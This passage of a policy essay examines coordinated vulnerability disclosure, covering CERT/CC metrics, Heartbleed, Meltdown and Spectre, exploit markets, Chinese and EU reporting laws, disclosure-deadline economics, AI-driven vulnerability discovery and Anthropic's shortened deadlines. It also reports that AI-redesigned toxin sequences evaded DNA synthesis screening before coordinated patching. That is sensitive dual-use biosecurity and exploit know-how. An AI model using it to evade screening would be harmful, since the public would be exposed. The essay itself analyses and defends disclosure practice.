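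To find out how often an ordering would arise by luck, Householder and Spring assume that every event able to happen next is equally likely. At the start, V, P, X or A could happen, so V has a 1 in 4 chance. After V, the candidates are F, P, X and A, and after F they are D, P, X and A. Once P has happened, three events remain, then two, then one. The chance of V-F-P-A-X-D is therefore

1/4 × 1/4 × 1/4 × 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/384, or about 0.26%

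### Do the results show skill?

One unlikely ordering proves little, so the test uses many cases and takes the preferences one at a time. A fix would be ready before the public knew in one case in nine by chance, because V must beat both P and X, and then F must beat them too. CERT/CC's *Discriminating Skill and Luck in Observations* defines skill as

(observed share − chance share) / (1 − chance share)

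This equals 0 when the results are no better than luck and 1 when every case meets the preference. CERT/CC's *Observing CVD in the Wild* applies it to 2,694 vulnerabilities that Microsoft patched between March 2017 and May 2020, and to a public database of 73,474 vulnerabilities from 2013 to 2019:

| Preferred order | Data | Observed | By chance | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix ready before the public knew | Microsoft | 96.9% | 11.1% | 0.965 |
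| Fix ready before attacks | Microsoft | 98.6% | 37.5% | 0.977 |
| Public knew before an exploit appeared | Public database | 98.4% | 50% | 0.968 |

The skill figures in the table come from the formula. For Microsoft, CERT/CC gives overall values of 0.969 and 0.986, which are the observed shares, but the difference is too small to affect the conclusion.

A bigger problem is the assumption that all possible next events are equally likely. CERT/CC's *Benchmarking CVD* acknowledges that this is hard to test, and cites research by the Cyentia Institute suggesting that about 95% of vulnerabilities are either patched before any attack or never attacked. If 95% is the right baseline for the second row, Microsoft's skill falls from 0.977 to about 0.71. That correction may be too severe, because good coordination probably helped produce the 95%. Still, much of the apparent success against attackers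 may be because they aren't interested in most flaws.

The first row is better evidence of coordination, because researchers and vendors largely control whether the public learns of a flaw before a patch exists. But the figures cover only flaws that Microsoft patched and exclude attacks that nobody noticed. The model also leaves out the time between events, so a patch released an hour before the first attack counts the same as one released a year before.

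### When many vendors share a flaw

When a vulnerability affects several vendors, CERT/CC's *CVD Case State Model Introduction* tracks vendor awareness (V), fix readiness (F) and fix deployment (D) separately for each participant, but treats public awareness (P) as common to all. Waiting for the slowest vendor before publishing protects every vendor's customers, but the vulnerability has to stay secret for longer. The vendors in Dan Kaminsky's case released their patches together, but later groups found this harder.

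Heartbleed, announced on 7 April 2014, was a flaw in OpenSSL, a free library that many websites used to encrypt connections. An attacker could ask a server to repeat a short message while claiming it was long. The server would then send back up to 64 kilobytes from its memory, which might include passwords or encryption keys. Neel Mehta of Google had found the flaw, and Google told the OpenSSL team on 1 April. Google and two companies that carry web traffic, Cloudflare and Akamai, protected their own systems before the announcement. Yahoo and Amazon learned of the flaw only when it was announced, and outsiders were soon extracting Yahoo users' passwords.

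The embargo ended early because Codenomicon, a Finnish security company, found the flaw independently. Finnish officials contacted the OpenSSL team on 7 April. The team had planned to publish on 9 April, but decided that a second discovery made waiting too dangerous. Several distributors of the Linux operating system had only a few hours' notice.

Protecting a few very large services early can protect many people. But the companies that heard early mostly did so through their own research or contacts, and nobody had agreed on criteria for choosing them. CERT/CC's *Maintaining Pre-Disclosure Secrecy* also raises the question of whether it is fair to tell one service provider and not another.

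Meltdown and Spectre needed a much longer embargo. These flaws arise because processors save time by guessing which instructions a program will need and running them in advance. The discarded guesses leave traces that an attacker may use to recover secret data. Google reported the problem to the chipmakers Intel, AMD and Arm in June 2017, and the companies eventually agreed to announce it on 9 January 2018. Makers of operating systems, browsers and cloud services also had to prepare changes.

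Linux programmers work in public, so outsiders could see them rushing to make a large change that slowed computers down. In late December an AMD engineer wrote on a public mailing list that AMD's chips did not need the change, and his explanation hinted at the nature of the flaw. On 2 January The Register reported on the work, and researchers began trying to reproduce the attack. The companies went public the next day, six days earlier than planned. Some smaller cloud providers and operating system projects had received little or no warning, and Intel had not told the US government's computer emergency team.

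This embargo could fail even if nobody leaked a full description of the flaw. CERT/CC warns that a determined person may be able to find a flaw just from knowing which component contains it.

Each additional participant also makes a leak more likely. CERT/CC calculates that if each participant has a 1 in 1,000 chance of revealing the secret, the chance of a leak is about 1% for a group of 10, 10% for a group of 100, and 63% for a group of 1,000. The arithmetic is the same as in the unilateralist's curse, though here a single careless person is enough. CERT/CC notified 1,643 vendors about a 2021 flaw in Log4j, widely used software that records what programs do. If that many vendors had been trying to keep a secret, the chance of a leak at the same rate would have been about 81%.

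The calculation treats each vendor as one person, but many of a vendor's employees may know about the flaw. It also omits time, although a leak is more likely over seven months than over seven days. CERT/CC considers a shorter embargo a more reliable safeguard than a smaller group, because excluding a vendor leaves its customers without a patch. However, a shorter embargo may lead to rushed patches that don't work.

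### Selling a flaw or keeping it

The process depends on the finder choosing to report the flaw instead of selling it to a broker who pays more than most bug bounties. In 2019 the broker Zerodium advertised up to $2.5 million for a method of taking over an Android phone without any action by its owner. Brokers sell mainly to governments, which use exploits for espionage and police investigations. In the six-event model, such a sale tends to mean that attacks begin before the vendor learns of the flaw, an order that CERT/CC describes as a complete failure of the repair process.

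Governments also find flaws. The United States has an internal review, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, in which agencies weigh the intelligence value of a flaw against the danger of leaving it unpatched. The White House published the rules in 2017, but outsiders still cannot check most of its decisions.

The argument for keeping a flaw secret is that it may help to stop an attack or gather important intelligence, and that the danger to the public is small if nobody else finds it. But someone can also steal the exploit. The US National Security Agency had reportedly used a Windows exploit called EternalBlue for more than five years. Microsoft released a patch in March 2017, and a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the stolen exploit in April. In May, the WannaCry worm used it to spread around the world, disrupting hospitals in Britain. Deployers who had not installed the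 patch share responsibility for the damage, but they would have had years longer to install it if the agency had told Microsoft sooner.

In 2015 a United Nations group of government experts agreed that states should encourage responsible reporting of vulnerabilities. The agreement is not legally binding, and governments that sign up to it can keep buying exploits. The Berlin think tank interface argues that governments need concrete guidance on how to put the agreement into practice.

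### From voluntary practice to legal duty

In September 2020, CISA's Binding Operational Directive 20-01 required US federal civilian agencies to publish vulnerability disclosure policies and respond to people who reported flaws in their systems. The directive did not apply to private companies or require researchers to report anything.

China went much further in September 2021, when it began requiring companies that make network products to report vulnerabilities in them to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of learning about them, whether or not a patch exists. The rules also restrict publication before a patch is ready and forbid sharing unpublished details with foreign organisations other than the product's maker. In November 2021, an engineer at Alibaba Cloud followed the usual international practice and reported the Log4j flaw to the Apache Software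 Foundation, which maintained the software. The ministry then suspended a cybersecurity partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not promptly told the ministry as well.

A ministry that receives reports this early can warn the operators of important systems. It also gets details of flaws that nobody can patch yet, and Western analysts suspect that China's intelligence services have access to those details. This is hard to prove because both the reports and any later attacks are secret.

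The European Union chose a narrower duty in its Cyber Resilience Act. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report severe security incidents and actively exploited vulnerabilities in digital products sold in the EU, as the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* explains. Under the law, a vulnerability counts as actively exploited only if there is reliable evidence that someone has used it without the system owner's permission. According to Mondaq's *Ready, respond, report*, a newly found flaw with no sign of malicious use does not have to be reported. The clock starts once the manufacturer is reasonably certain that exploitation has occurred:

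| Report on an exploited vulnerability | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Early warning | 24 hours after the manufacturer becomes aware |
| Fuller notification with an initial assessment | 72 hours after the manufacturer becomes aware |
| Final report | 14 days after a fix or other protective measure is available |

Manufacturers file all three through one website run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. A national response team receives each report first and forwards it to the teams in other member states where the product is available. Manufacturers must also inform affected users, according to Mondaq's *EU Cyber Resilience Act Incident Reporting Requirements Now Apply To Manufacturers*. Most of the law's other requirements apply from December 2027.

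While the EU was negotiating the law in 2023, more than fifty security specialists objected in an open letter that dozens of government agencies would gain access to a store of unpatched flaws. Spies or criminals might break into it, and the agencies might use what they learned. Sharing reports among national teams also increases the number of people who could leak them.

The final law addresses part of this objection. The early warning can be very short, and Help Net Security's *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that in exceptional circumstances a manufacturer can limit what ENISA sees until the national team releases the rest. The law also requires manufacturers to report only vulnerabilities that at least one attacker already knows about, whereas a Chinese company may have to report one that no attacker has found. But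 a flaw known to one criminal group could do far more damage if many groups learned of it, and even a brief report could tell a capable attacker which product to examine. By early October 2026, the reporting system had been running for less than a month, too short to judge whether the warnings help defenders more than the stored reports endanger them.

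## How long to wait before publishing: deadlines and the evidence on them

The EU's reporting deadlines apply only once someone has exploited a flaw. Most reported flaws show no sign of exploitation, and in most countries the finder decides how long to keep them private. A long wait gives the vendor time to write and test a patch, but someone else may find the flaw before the patch is ready. Shortening the wait makes the vendor hurry, but if the patch is late, publication reveals the flaw to attackers before anyone can repair it.

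The best length for a disclosure deadline therefore depends on how much faster vendors work under one and how likely someone else is to find the same flaw in the meantime, and AI models that find vulnerabilities are now changing both.

### A model of the deadline

In Arora, Telang and Xu (2008), *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, a planner acting in the public interest, such as CERT/CC, sets *T*, the protected period before publication. The vendor then chooses *τ* (tau), the time at which it releases a patch. A simplified version needs two more quantities. *C*(*τ*) is the cost of making the patch, which falls as the vendor takes longer, because hurried work is expensive. *L*(*τ*, *T*) is the loss users can expect from attacks. The vendor feels only a fraction *λ* (lambda) of that loss, mainly through its reputation, so it tries to minimise

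*C*(*τ*) + *λL*(*τ*, *T*)

while the cost to society is

*C*(*τ*) + *L*(*τ*, *T*)

The vendor usually bears only part of users' losses (*λ* is below 1), so it tends to patch too slowly. Before publication, users are harmed only if an attacker finds the flaw independently. After publication, any attacker can use it, so each day without a patch does more damage. A shorter wait before publication (*T*) makes this greater damage start earlier, which gives the vendor a reason to finish the patch sooner.

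An example with invented numbers shows how this can go right or wrong. Suppose the cost of a patch is $3.6 million divided by the number of days the vendor takes to produce it. A patch made in 60 days then costs $60,000, and one made in 30 days costs $120,000. Users lose $1,000 a day on average before publication and $10,000 a day after it. The losses stop when the patch arrives and everyone installs it. The vendor bears a quarter of the users' losses.

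| Deadline | Patch arrives | Days public without a patch | Total cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Day 120 | 0 | $150,000 |
| 90 days | Day 90 | 0 | $130,000 |
| 60 days | Day 60 | 0 | $120,000 |
| 30 days | Day 38 | 8 | about $204,000 |

The 60-day deadline gives the best result, while the 30-day deadline is worse than no deadline. The 30-day deadline makes the vendor much faster, but the vendor would rather miss it by eight days than pay for an even quicker patch, and its customers bear most of the harm from that delay.

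Arora and colleagues likewise conclude that the planner should shorten the protected period to hurry the vendor, and that under the best policy the patch and the publication sometimes come out together. They also find that a longer period does not always produce a better patch. If some users can protect themselves without a patch, for example by switching off the faulty feature, the planner can publish earlier, though users who cannot may be worse off.

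### Do vendors patch faster?

Arora, Krishnan and colleagues tested part of this in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010), using records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, the company that ran Bugtraq. They compared how quickly vendors patched flaws before and after the flaws became public. Disclosure made a vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. For example, if a vendor had a 1% chance each day of finishing a patch, disclosure would cut the average wait from 100 days to about 40. Open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse, released patches faster than companies selling closed products, and vendors patched severe flaws faster than minor ones.

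This is good evidence that publicity prompts vendors to act, but the flaws that became public were not chosen at random, so the two groups may have differed in ways the researchers could not measure. The evidence also concerns actual publication, whereas a deadline is meant to get the same effort from vendors by threatening it.

Google's Project Zero has the best-known record of threatening to publish. Since 2014, it has given vendors 90 days to patch a flaw before publishing it. For more than a decade before that, Google's researchers had let vendors choose the publication date. Many patches took over six months, and some never came. By the team's own account (Google Project Zero, 2019, last updated July 2025), vendors working under the deadline had fixed 95.5% of 2,131 flaws in time, and the team had published the other 95 without a patch.

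That percentage includes patches that arrived during a grace period. Since February 2015, the team has allowed up to 14 more days if the vendor promises a patch within that time. Of 1,927 flaws reported since then, vendors fixed 1,629 (about 85%) within 90 days and another 238 during the grace period. So many patches in those 14 days suggest that vendors were working to the deadline. The team had also made ten larger exceptions, including 216 days for Meltdown and Spectre.

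Google Project Zero also reports that one vendor's response time improved by 40% over seven years and that another doubled the frequency of its security updates. These are the team's own before-and-after comparisons, and vendors had other reasons to improve over the same years. The team also acknowledges that some vendors prioritized its reports over those without deadlines. Part of the gain may therefore have come from making users wait longer for other patches, and vendors could not put every report first if all researchers set deadlines.

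When a vendor misses the deadline, the flaw becomes public before users have a patch. The team argues that publishing a few such flaws barely helps attackers. Its reports usually describe only one link in the chain of flaws needed for a practical attack, and anyone skilled enough to build the rest could probably have found another way in. That argument was reasonable when building an exploit took rare skill, but it is weaker now that Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model from Anthropic, can build some exploits by itself.

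Project Zero has kept its 90-day deadline, but since 2021 it has waited a further 30 days after a timely patch before publishing the details. ITPro's *Google's Project Zero trials 120 day disclosure window for new software flaws* describes this as a cushion for businesses that need time to install patches. Project Zero will not wait longer because attackers study patches to work out what they fix, while most defenders don't have time to do this and need the details. The speed of the first React exploit supports this reasoning.

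In July 2025 Project Zero began announcing, within about a week of each report, which vendor it had told, which product was affected and when the deadline would expire. Willis (2025), who announced the change, was concerned about flaws in components such as chips and their drivers. A chipmaker may send a patch to phone manufacturers promptly, but the phone's owner is protected only after installing an update that contains it. An early announcement lets manufacturers ask the chipmaker about the coming patch. Attackers can also use it to decide where to look, though the team thinks the name of a large product gives away very little.

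### How often does someone else find the same flaw?

If others find a flaw at a constant rate *r*, the chance that at least one of them does so within time *T* is

1 − exp(−*rT*)

where exp is the exponential function. The result depends heavily on *r*, and the two main attempts to measure rediscovery, both from 2017, gave very different pictures.

In the RAND report *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart studied more than 200 zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to the vendor) that a private group had found and built exploits for between 2002 and 2016. They checked how many had since become public through someone else's work. For a given stockpile, the share was about 5.7% after a year, according to CyberScoop. The flaws survived for 6.9 years on average, but The Intercept (2017) reports that a quarter lasted less than 18 months and another quarter lasted a decade or more.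 Severe flaws did not disappear any sooner than minor ones.

A 5.7% chance over a year corresponds to an *r* of about 0.059 a year. The table sets the resulting figures beside a much higher rate, a 20% chance each month, which is an assumption for illustration and not a measurement:

| Chance of rediscovery | Within 90 days | Within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 5.7% a year (RAND) | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| 20% a month (illustrative) | 49% | 20% |

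At RAND's rate, cutting the wait from 90 days to 30 would prevent about one rediscovery per 100 flaws. At the higher rate, it would prevent about 29. Both figures assume that the patch is ready when the period ends. If vendors took as long as before, any flaw that needed more than 30 days to patch would be published before its patch was ready, even though no one else might have rediscovered it by then.

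The formula is also only an approximation, because some flaws are much easier to find than others. RAND measured 0.87% after 90 days, lower than the 1.4% in the table, and 40% after 14 years, whereas a constant rate would give about 56%. One likely reason is that others find the easy flaws early and leave the hard ones.

*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) counted duplicates among more than 4,300 vulnerabilities in open-source software, including the Chrome and Firefox browsers and the Android phone system. The first version, published in July, gave a rediscovery rate as high as 19.6% for 2016. Later that month, Herr and Schneier (2017), in *What You See Is What You Get*, acknowledged two mistakes. The October revision of *Taking Stock* put the rate at 12.7% overall, 10.8% for Chrome and 21.9% for Android.

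These percentages give the share of flaws in the data that more than one person found, while RAND's figures are yearly rates, so the percentages cannot simply replace *r* in the formula. The two teams also studied different kinds of flaw. A group that builds exploits keeps the flaws that others have not noticed, which favours obscure ones. Public bug trackers contain flaws that researchers chose to report, often while many people were searching the same popular program with similar tools.

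Neither team could count the discoveries that matter most, those that attackers kept secret. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* makes this point about RAND's data, which it also calls small and possibly unrepresentative. RAND's figure could be too low because it misses secret discoveries. It could also overstate the danger from any single adversary, because it includes discoveries by everyone who published.

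Herr and colleagues found that more than 60% of rediscoveries in Chrome and Android happened within a month of the original disclosure. For Chrome, that means at least 6.5% of flaws were rediscovered in the first month and at most 4.3% later. If the pattern still holds, even a 30-day deadline would come too late for most rediscoveries, and a shorter deadline would help less than the constant-rate formula suggests.

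### The flood of 2026

Anthropic released Mythos Preview to selected organisations in April 2026 and used it to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. By May it had flagged 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic and six security firms had assessed 1,752 of these 6,202 and confirmed more than 90% of those they assessed. By Anthropic's count, the projects' maintainers had patched 97 flaws.

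The model had made flaws easy to find, but people still had to check and repair them. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. In its disclosure policy, Anthropic now promises to try to agree on a manageable pace with a project before sending it many reports, unless attackers are already using the flaws.

Maintainers had already been struggling with false AI-generated reports. In January 2026 Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, announced the end of its bug bounty. People hoping for a payment had been sending plausible reports of flaws that did not exist, many written with AI, and a small team had to investigate each one. Ending the payments removed a reason to send false reports, but it does not help with large numbers of valid ones, which take even longer to handle because someone has to write the patches.

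The backlog has grown since May. On its public dashboard, Anthropic gives these totals for 2 November 2026:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Known to be patched | 629 |

The top figure overstates the number of real flaws because, as Anthropic's *About this dashboard* explains, it includes every distinct crash or hypothesis that a model produced. Some of the reports will also be wrong, because Anthropic sent 3,225 of them to maintainers without having the outside firms check them. But the firms confirmed 94% of what they reviewed, so most of the reports are probably sound.

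Only about 12% of the reported flaws had a known patch. Many reports were recent, and maintainers may have fixed some flaws without Anthropic noticing. Still, the number of patches rose by 532 in a little over five months, or roughly 100 a month. At that pace, the remaining 4,458 reports would take more than three years to clear, even if no more arrived.

Anthropic also found it hard to keep to its own deadline. About three weeks after the dashboard opened, VulnCheck, a company that sells information about vulnerabilities, complained that ten findings had passed the 90-day limit unpublished. Another 168 were due to reach it within a month. Publishing them on time might have put users of projects with overworked maintainers at risk, but vendors have less reason to hurry once they see deadlines pass without consequence. In November Anthropic confirmed that some serious flaws were still private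 more than 90 days after it had reported them.

### Anthropic's move to 30 days

On 16 November 2026 Anthropic announced that it would shorten its deadlines for flaws reported from 1 January 2027. In Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), the limit for a high or critical flaw falls to 30 days and the limit for any other to 45. Overdue reports of serious flaws get 30 more days before Anthropic publishes them. The new limits compare with the old ones and with Project Zero's as follows:

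| Policy | Time for a patch | Wait after the patch before full details | If attackers are using the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Project Zero | 90 days, plus up to 14 | 30 days | 7 days |
| Anthropic, reports before 2027 | 90 days | 45 days | 7 days |
| Anthropic, reports from 2027 | 30 or 45 days | 30 days | 7 days |

If a maintainer does not answer, Anthropic will try to bring in an outside coordinator after 15 days instead of 30. It will negotiate a longer timetable if the flaw is in critical infrastructure that is hard to update, or if fixing it requires changing a technical standard.

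Anthropic says maintainers should need less time because AI can now help write patches. It also says a flaw that one model can find is increasingly likely to be found by another, so it is less likely to stay secret for 90 days. The company reports "a higher rate of vulnerability rediscovery" but gives no figure.

That missing figure matters because the case for 30 days is weak at RAND's rate and strong at 20% a month. The rate has plausibly risen, since people using similar models on the same public code will tend to find the same flaws, as people using similar tools did in Chrome. Anthropic could help settle the question by publishing how many of its reports were duplicates and how soon the other report arrived. Those figures would still leave out attackers who found a flaw and kept quiet.

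The claim about faster patches is easier to check, and the evidence so far is mixed. Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* lists 57 flaws that the team reported in 2026 and vendors had dealt with by 3 November. Vendors took a median of 42 days, and dealt with only 19 of the 57 within 30 days. They had 90 days, so some could presumably have gone faster. But these figures leave out 50 flaws that were still open, which makes vendors look quicker than they were.

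Repair times vary widely between vendors. The volunteers behind FreeType, a library for displaying fonts, fixed each of four flaws within four days. The Linux kernel's developers took 7 to 31 days, and Samsung took 36 to 94. This fits the 2010 finding that open-source projects patch faster, and Anthropic's reports go mostly to such projects. But FreeType had only four reports from Project Zero to handle, not hundreds. A patch to a shared library also protects nobody until other companies put it into their products. For 46 of the 57 flaws, Project Zero did not know when the fix first reached a user's device.

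The maintainers who asked Anthropic to slow down were already short of time, and a shorter deadline adds to the problem. They have to confirm each report, fix the code without breaking programs that depend on it, and release a new version, often in their spare time. Even if a model drafts the patch, the maintainer has to read it and is responsible for it. Anthropic acknowledges that the shorter deadline may add pressure. It says it will include a patch or temporary protection with its reports where possible, and it offers maintainers free scanning and access to its models.

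In the invented example from earlier, suppose AI made rediscovery so common that users lost four times as much each day before publication. The best date for a patch would move from day 60 to day 30, but a vendor given a 30-day deadline would still take 38 days. If AI also halved the cost of making a patch, the vendor would meet the deadline. If a backlog doubled the cost instead, the patch would arrive on about day 54, after attackers had known about the flaw for 24 days.

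Anthropic has limited this danger by exempting AI findings that no person has reviewed from the deadline. The exemption could cover many reports. Well over half of those sent by November had not gone through the outside firms, though Anthropic's own staff may have reviewed some of them. Maintainers would then have no deadline for the reports most likely to be false, but they could still receive many of them.

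About two weeks before Anthropic's announcement, Google Project Zero was still giving vendors 90 days to fix flaws. Those it had reported at the end of October had deadlines in late January 2027. Six of its reports from 2026 had passed their deadlines without a fix, and five of those concerned Google's own Android software and Pixel phones. The oldest of the six had been open for more than seven months.

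CERT/CC had already adopted a 45-day limit in 2000, but its reports did not arrive in the thousands. According to *Policy Pulse* (2026), about 20 organisations launched Akrites in June 2026, a shared response team run through the Linux Foundation that is meant to give critical open-source projects extra help and a single disclosure process. Anthropic and Google are both founding members. Even so, from January a maintainer could have 30 days to fix a serious flaw reported by Anthropic and 90 days to fix a similar one reported by Google, unless Google's Project Zero also shortens its limit.

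## Why restraint held in some cases and failed in others

Anthropic and Google disagree about whether a maintainer should get 30 days or 90 to repair a flaw, but both assume that there is a maintainer. Biologists who discover a danger often have nobody comparable to tell. That explains much of why the two fields restrain themselves so differently, but the cases differ in other ways too:

| | Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Bird flu, 2012–13 | US funding pause, 2014–17 | Heritable editing, from 2015 | Mirror life, from 2024 | Software flaws, since about 2000 |
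|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who could do the work? | Few laboratories | Few laboratories | 21 funded projects | Any group able to edit embryos | Nobody yet | Anyone with a copy |
| Is cheating visible? | Often, to suppliers | Mostly on publication | To the funder | To confidants | Few warning signs | Early publication is, secret sale is not |
| Cost of waiting | Seven months | A year | Three years | Low for the Shenzhen couples | Low | Attackers may find the flaw |
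| Money or national rivalry | One patent application | Disputes over virus sharing | Research grants | Clinics and start-ups | Little so far | Bounties, brokers, governments |
| Can someone fix the problem? | Partly, with weakened bacteria | Slowly, if at all | Slowly, if at all | No | No | Usually the vendor |
| Who is harmed? | Laboratory staff, the public | The public | The public | The child and descendants | Potentially most life | Users |
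| Sanction | None at first | None | Loss of funding | None in the norm itself | US funding ban | Publication, for slow vendors |
| Defined exit? | Yes, a conference | 60 days, then unclear | Yes, a new policy | No, an undefined consensus | Only strong evidence of safety | Yes, a patch or deadline |
| Did it hold? | Yes | As far as anyone knows | Yes, with exemptions | No | Not yet tested | Usually, with leaks |

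The most obvious explanation is the size of the group, but it only partly accounts for the difference. The molecular biologists of 1974 and the influenza researchers of 2012 worked in small fields, which made a breach less likely, and nobody has found a clear breach of either pause. But a breach may take very few people, and He Jiankui needed just a few collaborators. Restraint is also possible in a field open to anyone, since coordinated disclosure has become normal in software security.

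About sixty outsiders knew about or suspected the experiment in Shenzhen, so secrecy does not fully explain that failure either. Visibility helps only if the people who notice a breach are willing and able to act.

Agreeing in advance on how a pause can end seems to affect how it ends more than whether people comply with it. The influenza researchers kept to their pause for ten months after the original 60 days ran out, although nobody had settled who could end it. Problems arose when they ended it themselves.

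The recombinant DNA moratorium shows that a short pause can hold without sanctions. Nobody knows whether researchers would have complied if a rival company had been about to win a valuable market.

### When publication helps defenders

Shevlane and Dafoe offer a way to judge whether publishing a piece of knowledge would help attackers or defenders more. To judge how much it would help attackers, they ask whether attackers could use the knowledge and whether they would have obtained it anyway, by discovering it or getting it from one another. Publication makes the most difference to attackers who are skilled enough to apply a result but not to discover it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of ability the "Goldilocks zone".

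Redacting the bird flu papers would have stopped only attackers who were skilled enough to use the missing details but not to work them out. Withholding a working software exploit also stops people with hardly any skill, who could run the code but not write it. This is a reason to withhold exploit code even after announcing a flaw.

How much publication helps defenders also depends on how many more people would start looking for a solution, whether one exists, and how much it would cost to put into use. Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of uranium enrichment research. Publishing it in the 1960s would have helped a country build a bomb, but a centrifuge design would not have helped anyone build a better shelter.

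The framework deals mainly with deliberate misuse and leaves out the other benefits of publication, such as new medicines. A paper could therefore make the world slightly less secure and still be worth publishing. The framework also assigns no weights to its factors, so two people could agree on every factor and still disagree about whether to publish the paper.

Shevlane and Dafoe wrote their 2020 paper because AI researchers were borrowing arguments from software security. OpenAI had described its staged release of GPT-2 as "an experiment in responsible disclosure". Critics of the staged release also cited security practice. Richard Socher, chief scientist at the software company Salesforce, gave it as a reason to release his team's text generator in full. One of the Brown University students who copied GPT-2 noted that security researchers often wait only about a month before disclosing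 a flaw.

The comparison assumes that defenders can use the time or the information. Shevlane and Dafoe describe criminals who used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. The criminals exploited people's trust in a familiar voice, which no company can patch. Warning users of a danger so that they can "decide for themselves" is useful only if they have a reasonable way to protect themselves. The researcher who published the master-key flaw in 2003 came from computer security, where publishing flaws was normal. Locksmiths, who would have had to replace the locks, called him irresponsible.

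### Owners and patches

Software usually has an owner who can repair a flaw, and the person who finds the flaw can hurry the owner by threatening to publish it. Once users have the patch, there is much less reason to keep the flaw secret.

No one is responsible for fixing the human immune system in the way a vendor is responsible for fixing its software. Fouchier and Kawaoka could have warned every health ministry in confidence, but no ministry could have made its population immune to a new influenza virus within 90 days. Threatening to publish would have been pointless, because the ministries were not neglecting a repair they knew how to make. With no repair to wait for, there was also no obvious date when publication would become safe.

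Biology and software security also differ in whether the danger already exists. A software flaw exists whether or not anyone looks for it, but a mirror bacterium will probably never exist unless someone builds one. Biologists can therefore prevent some dangers by not doing the work, whereas a security researcher who stops looking leaves the flaw for someone else to find. The master-key case helps separate this explanation from the possibility of repair. That flaw already existed, as software flaws do, but it had no cheap repair, and the people responsible for the locks objected to publication. This suggests that the possibility of repair matters in its own right.

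The contrast between the fields has exceptions. Some software has no active vendor to fix its flaws, and biologists can sometimes fix part of a problem. In 1975 they planned to make recombinant DNA experiments safer by using weakened bacteria, and this plan helped them agree to end their moratorium.

### Coordinated disclosure in biology

If coordinated disclosure works because someone owns the flawed product and can patch it, biologists should be able to use it when the flaw is in a product that someone maintains. The Paraphrase Project tested this on the software that screens DNA orders.

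Laboratories order custom DNA from commercial suppliers, many of which check each order against sequences from known toxins and pathogens. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) describes DNA synthesis as a critical control point because it turns a digital design into a physical molecule.

In a computer study in autumn 2023, Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and his colleague Bruce Wittmann tested whether DNA screening software would notice altered versions of a known toxin. They used AI to change the toxin's sequence while trying to preserve its structure. According to Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project*, they tested the designs with two large DNA suppliers, and the screening software missed them. The Tech (2025), a student newspaper at MIT, reports that there were four companies and that virtually all the potentially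 harmful sequences passed.

The pair presented the work at a workshop that October. Greg McKelvey, then the biosecurity lead at the US National Security Council, advised them not to distribute their paper. Horvitz consulted Microsoft's security specialists, and the team adopted a procedure modelled on the computer emergency response teams that began after the Morris worm.

They then had to decide whom to tell. Jake Beal of RTX BBN Technologies, which makes screening software, helped work out the rule. The team saw little point in excluding anyone who had the tools and skill to repeat the experiment within a few hours. Twelve people eventually contributed, from eight organisations that included suppliers, makers of screening software and a biosecurity non-profit. The group was about as small as the one that met at Microsoft in 2008 to repair the Kaminsky flaw.

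Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes ten months of confidential work on testing methods and patches. The team published its paper in *Science* on 2 October 2025, about two years after the project began. Microsoft says suppliers around the world had adopted the patches by then.

Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues report in *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders* that some tools did not reliably detect the altered sequences at the start. By the end, the tools detected on average 97% of the versions judged more likely to work like the original protein. That judgement came from computer measures, so the figure does not show how many of the missed designs, if any, would have been harmful. A supplier using a weaker tool may also have less protection than the average indicates.

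Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) have since put four patched tools through a harder test in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*. Two performed well without further changes, and newer versions of the other two improved. They also cite laboratory work on harmless proteins, which suggests that current design tools may not be good enough to evade updated screening while keeping a protein working. But they expect screening that relies on similarity to known sequences to become less effective as design tools improve. Screening tools will therefore need repeated updates and perhaps a different method, whereas a software patch can remove a particular flaw for good.

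The team also had to publish enough for other scientists to check and extend the work. The team and the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), the non-profit involved in the project, sorted the data and code into tiers by potential danger. Researchers who want restricted material must give their identity, employer and purpose. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request, and successful applicants sign an agreement that includes confidentiality terms. IBBIS can release material more widely if the danger falls. Microsoft provided an endowment to keep the system running, and the arrangement allows another organisation to take over if IBBIS closes.

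In 2012 WHO's advisers rejected redaction of the bird flu papers largely because no system existed for sharing the full versions only with approved scientists, and nobody could build one in time. The Paraphrase team built such a system before publishing and found someone to pay for it. Microsoft believes that *Science* was the first leading journal to formally endorse this kind of tiered access for dangerous information. The committee will face a harder test in deciding consistently when qualified scientists in rival countries apply for access.

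The project supports the explanation based on owners and patches, because it succeeded by repairing software and did nothing to make people less vulnerable to toxins. The flaw also existed before anyone looked for it, so this case cannot show whether it mattered more that a flaw existed or that an owner did.

The patches also protect the public only where suppliers screen. According to *Practical Questions for Securing Nucleic Acid Synthesis*, no government required screening in 2024, although companies holding most of the world market did it voluntarily. Those companies had to pay experts to examine suspicious orders, which put them at a disadvantage against competitors that did not screen. The disadvantage grows as DNA gets cheaper, because screening then makes up a larger share of the price. Screening also mostly protects people who are not the supplier's customers, unlike a software patch,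 which protects the vendor's own customers.

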